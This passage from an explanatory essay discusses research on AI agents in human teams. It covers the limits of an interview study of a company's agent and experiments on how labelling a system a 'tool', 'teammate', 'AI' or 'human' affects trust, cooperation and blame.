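This advice is sensible but harder to follow with an AI than with a person. Someone who does difficult work well can usually be trusted with easier work. Team Agent could be excellent at finding faults and terrible at judging when to speak, so its success at one task did not reliably predict its success at another. A team would have to expand the agent's permissions one task at a time and check again after each software update.

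The agent's core developers are among the paper's authors and might want the agent to look good. Separate researchers from the same company chose the participants, conducted the interviews and analysed the results, and the developers saw only final findings and anonymous quotations. The paper reports many failures, so there is little sign that the developers softened it.

The evidence has more serious limits. Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often. The researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions, so the mix of opinions doesn't show what most users thought. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The study did not measure whether teams got more done. Google employees may also be more patient with experimental software than staff at a hospital or a bank.

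### Does the label matter?

To learn how calling a machine a "tool" or a "teammate" affects people, researchers would have to give two groups the same machine and change only what they call it. They would then measure how often people accept the machine's good and bad advice, and whom they blame for mistakes. Several studies come close, but their results conflict, partly because they changed different things.

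Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon ran an early study in 1996. They told some people that they were on a team with a computer, and some that their own evaluation would also depend on the computer's work. Shared evaluation made people see the computer as friendlier and more like themselves, and follow its suggestions more. The team label did not have these effects.

In *From Tools to Teammates*, a 2022 review of research on machine teammates, Rix reports that framing a system as a teammate improves results and makes people accept it more, but that team labels worked only when another team was present. In one study, researchers designed a writing system to seem like a teammate, but only half the participants saw it as one.

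Rix treats greater acceptance as a benefit, but it becomes over-trust if the machine is often wrong.

Other experiments compare a different pair of labels, "AI" and "human". Rix describes research in which teams communicated and coordinated worse after being told that a member was artificial. This happened even when a person was secretly operating the supposed machine, so the label must have caused at least some of the difference.

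*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found much smaller effects in games where people decided how much to contribute to a group. Ratings of trust and fairness were similar whether the researchers called one member an AI or a human, although people felt slightly less pressure to go along with an AI. The group's behavior predicted cooperation better than the label did. Players saw only anonymous group totals, so there was no conversation for the label to disrupt, which may explain why the results differ from those in Rix's review.

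In that experiment, most people who played with the supposed AI considered it part of the team, though more a tool than a teammate, and said they would not blame it for failures. This is some evidence against the worry that people will shift blame onto a machine on their team. But little was at stake in the game, and people may answer differently after a crash or a lost job.

Trust ratings can also be a poor guide to a machine's influence. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams worked on a puzzle with an AI assistant that gave either helpful or unhelpful clues. People rated the unhelpful assistant as much less trustworthy and less intelligent, but it still drew their attention to whatever it mentioned and affected the words they used with each other. So even if calling an unreliable assistant a "tool" makes a team trust it less, its suggestions may still shape what the team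 discusses.
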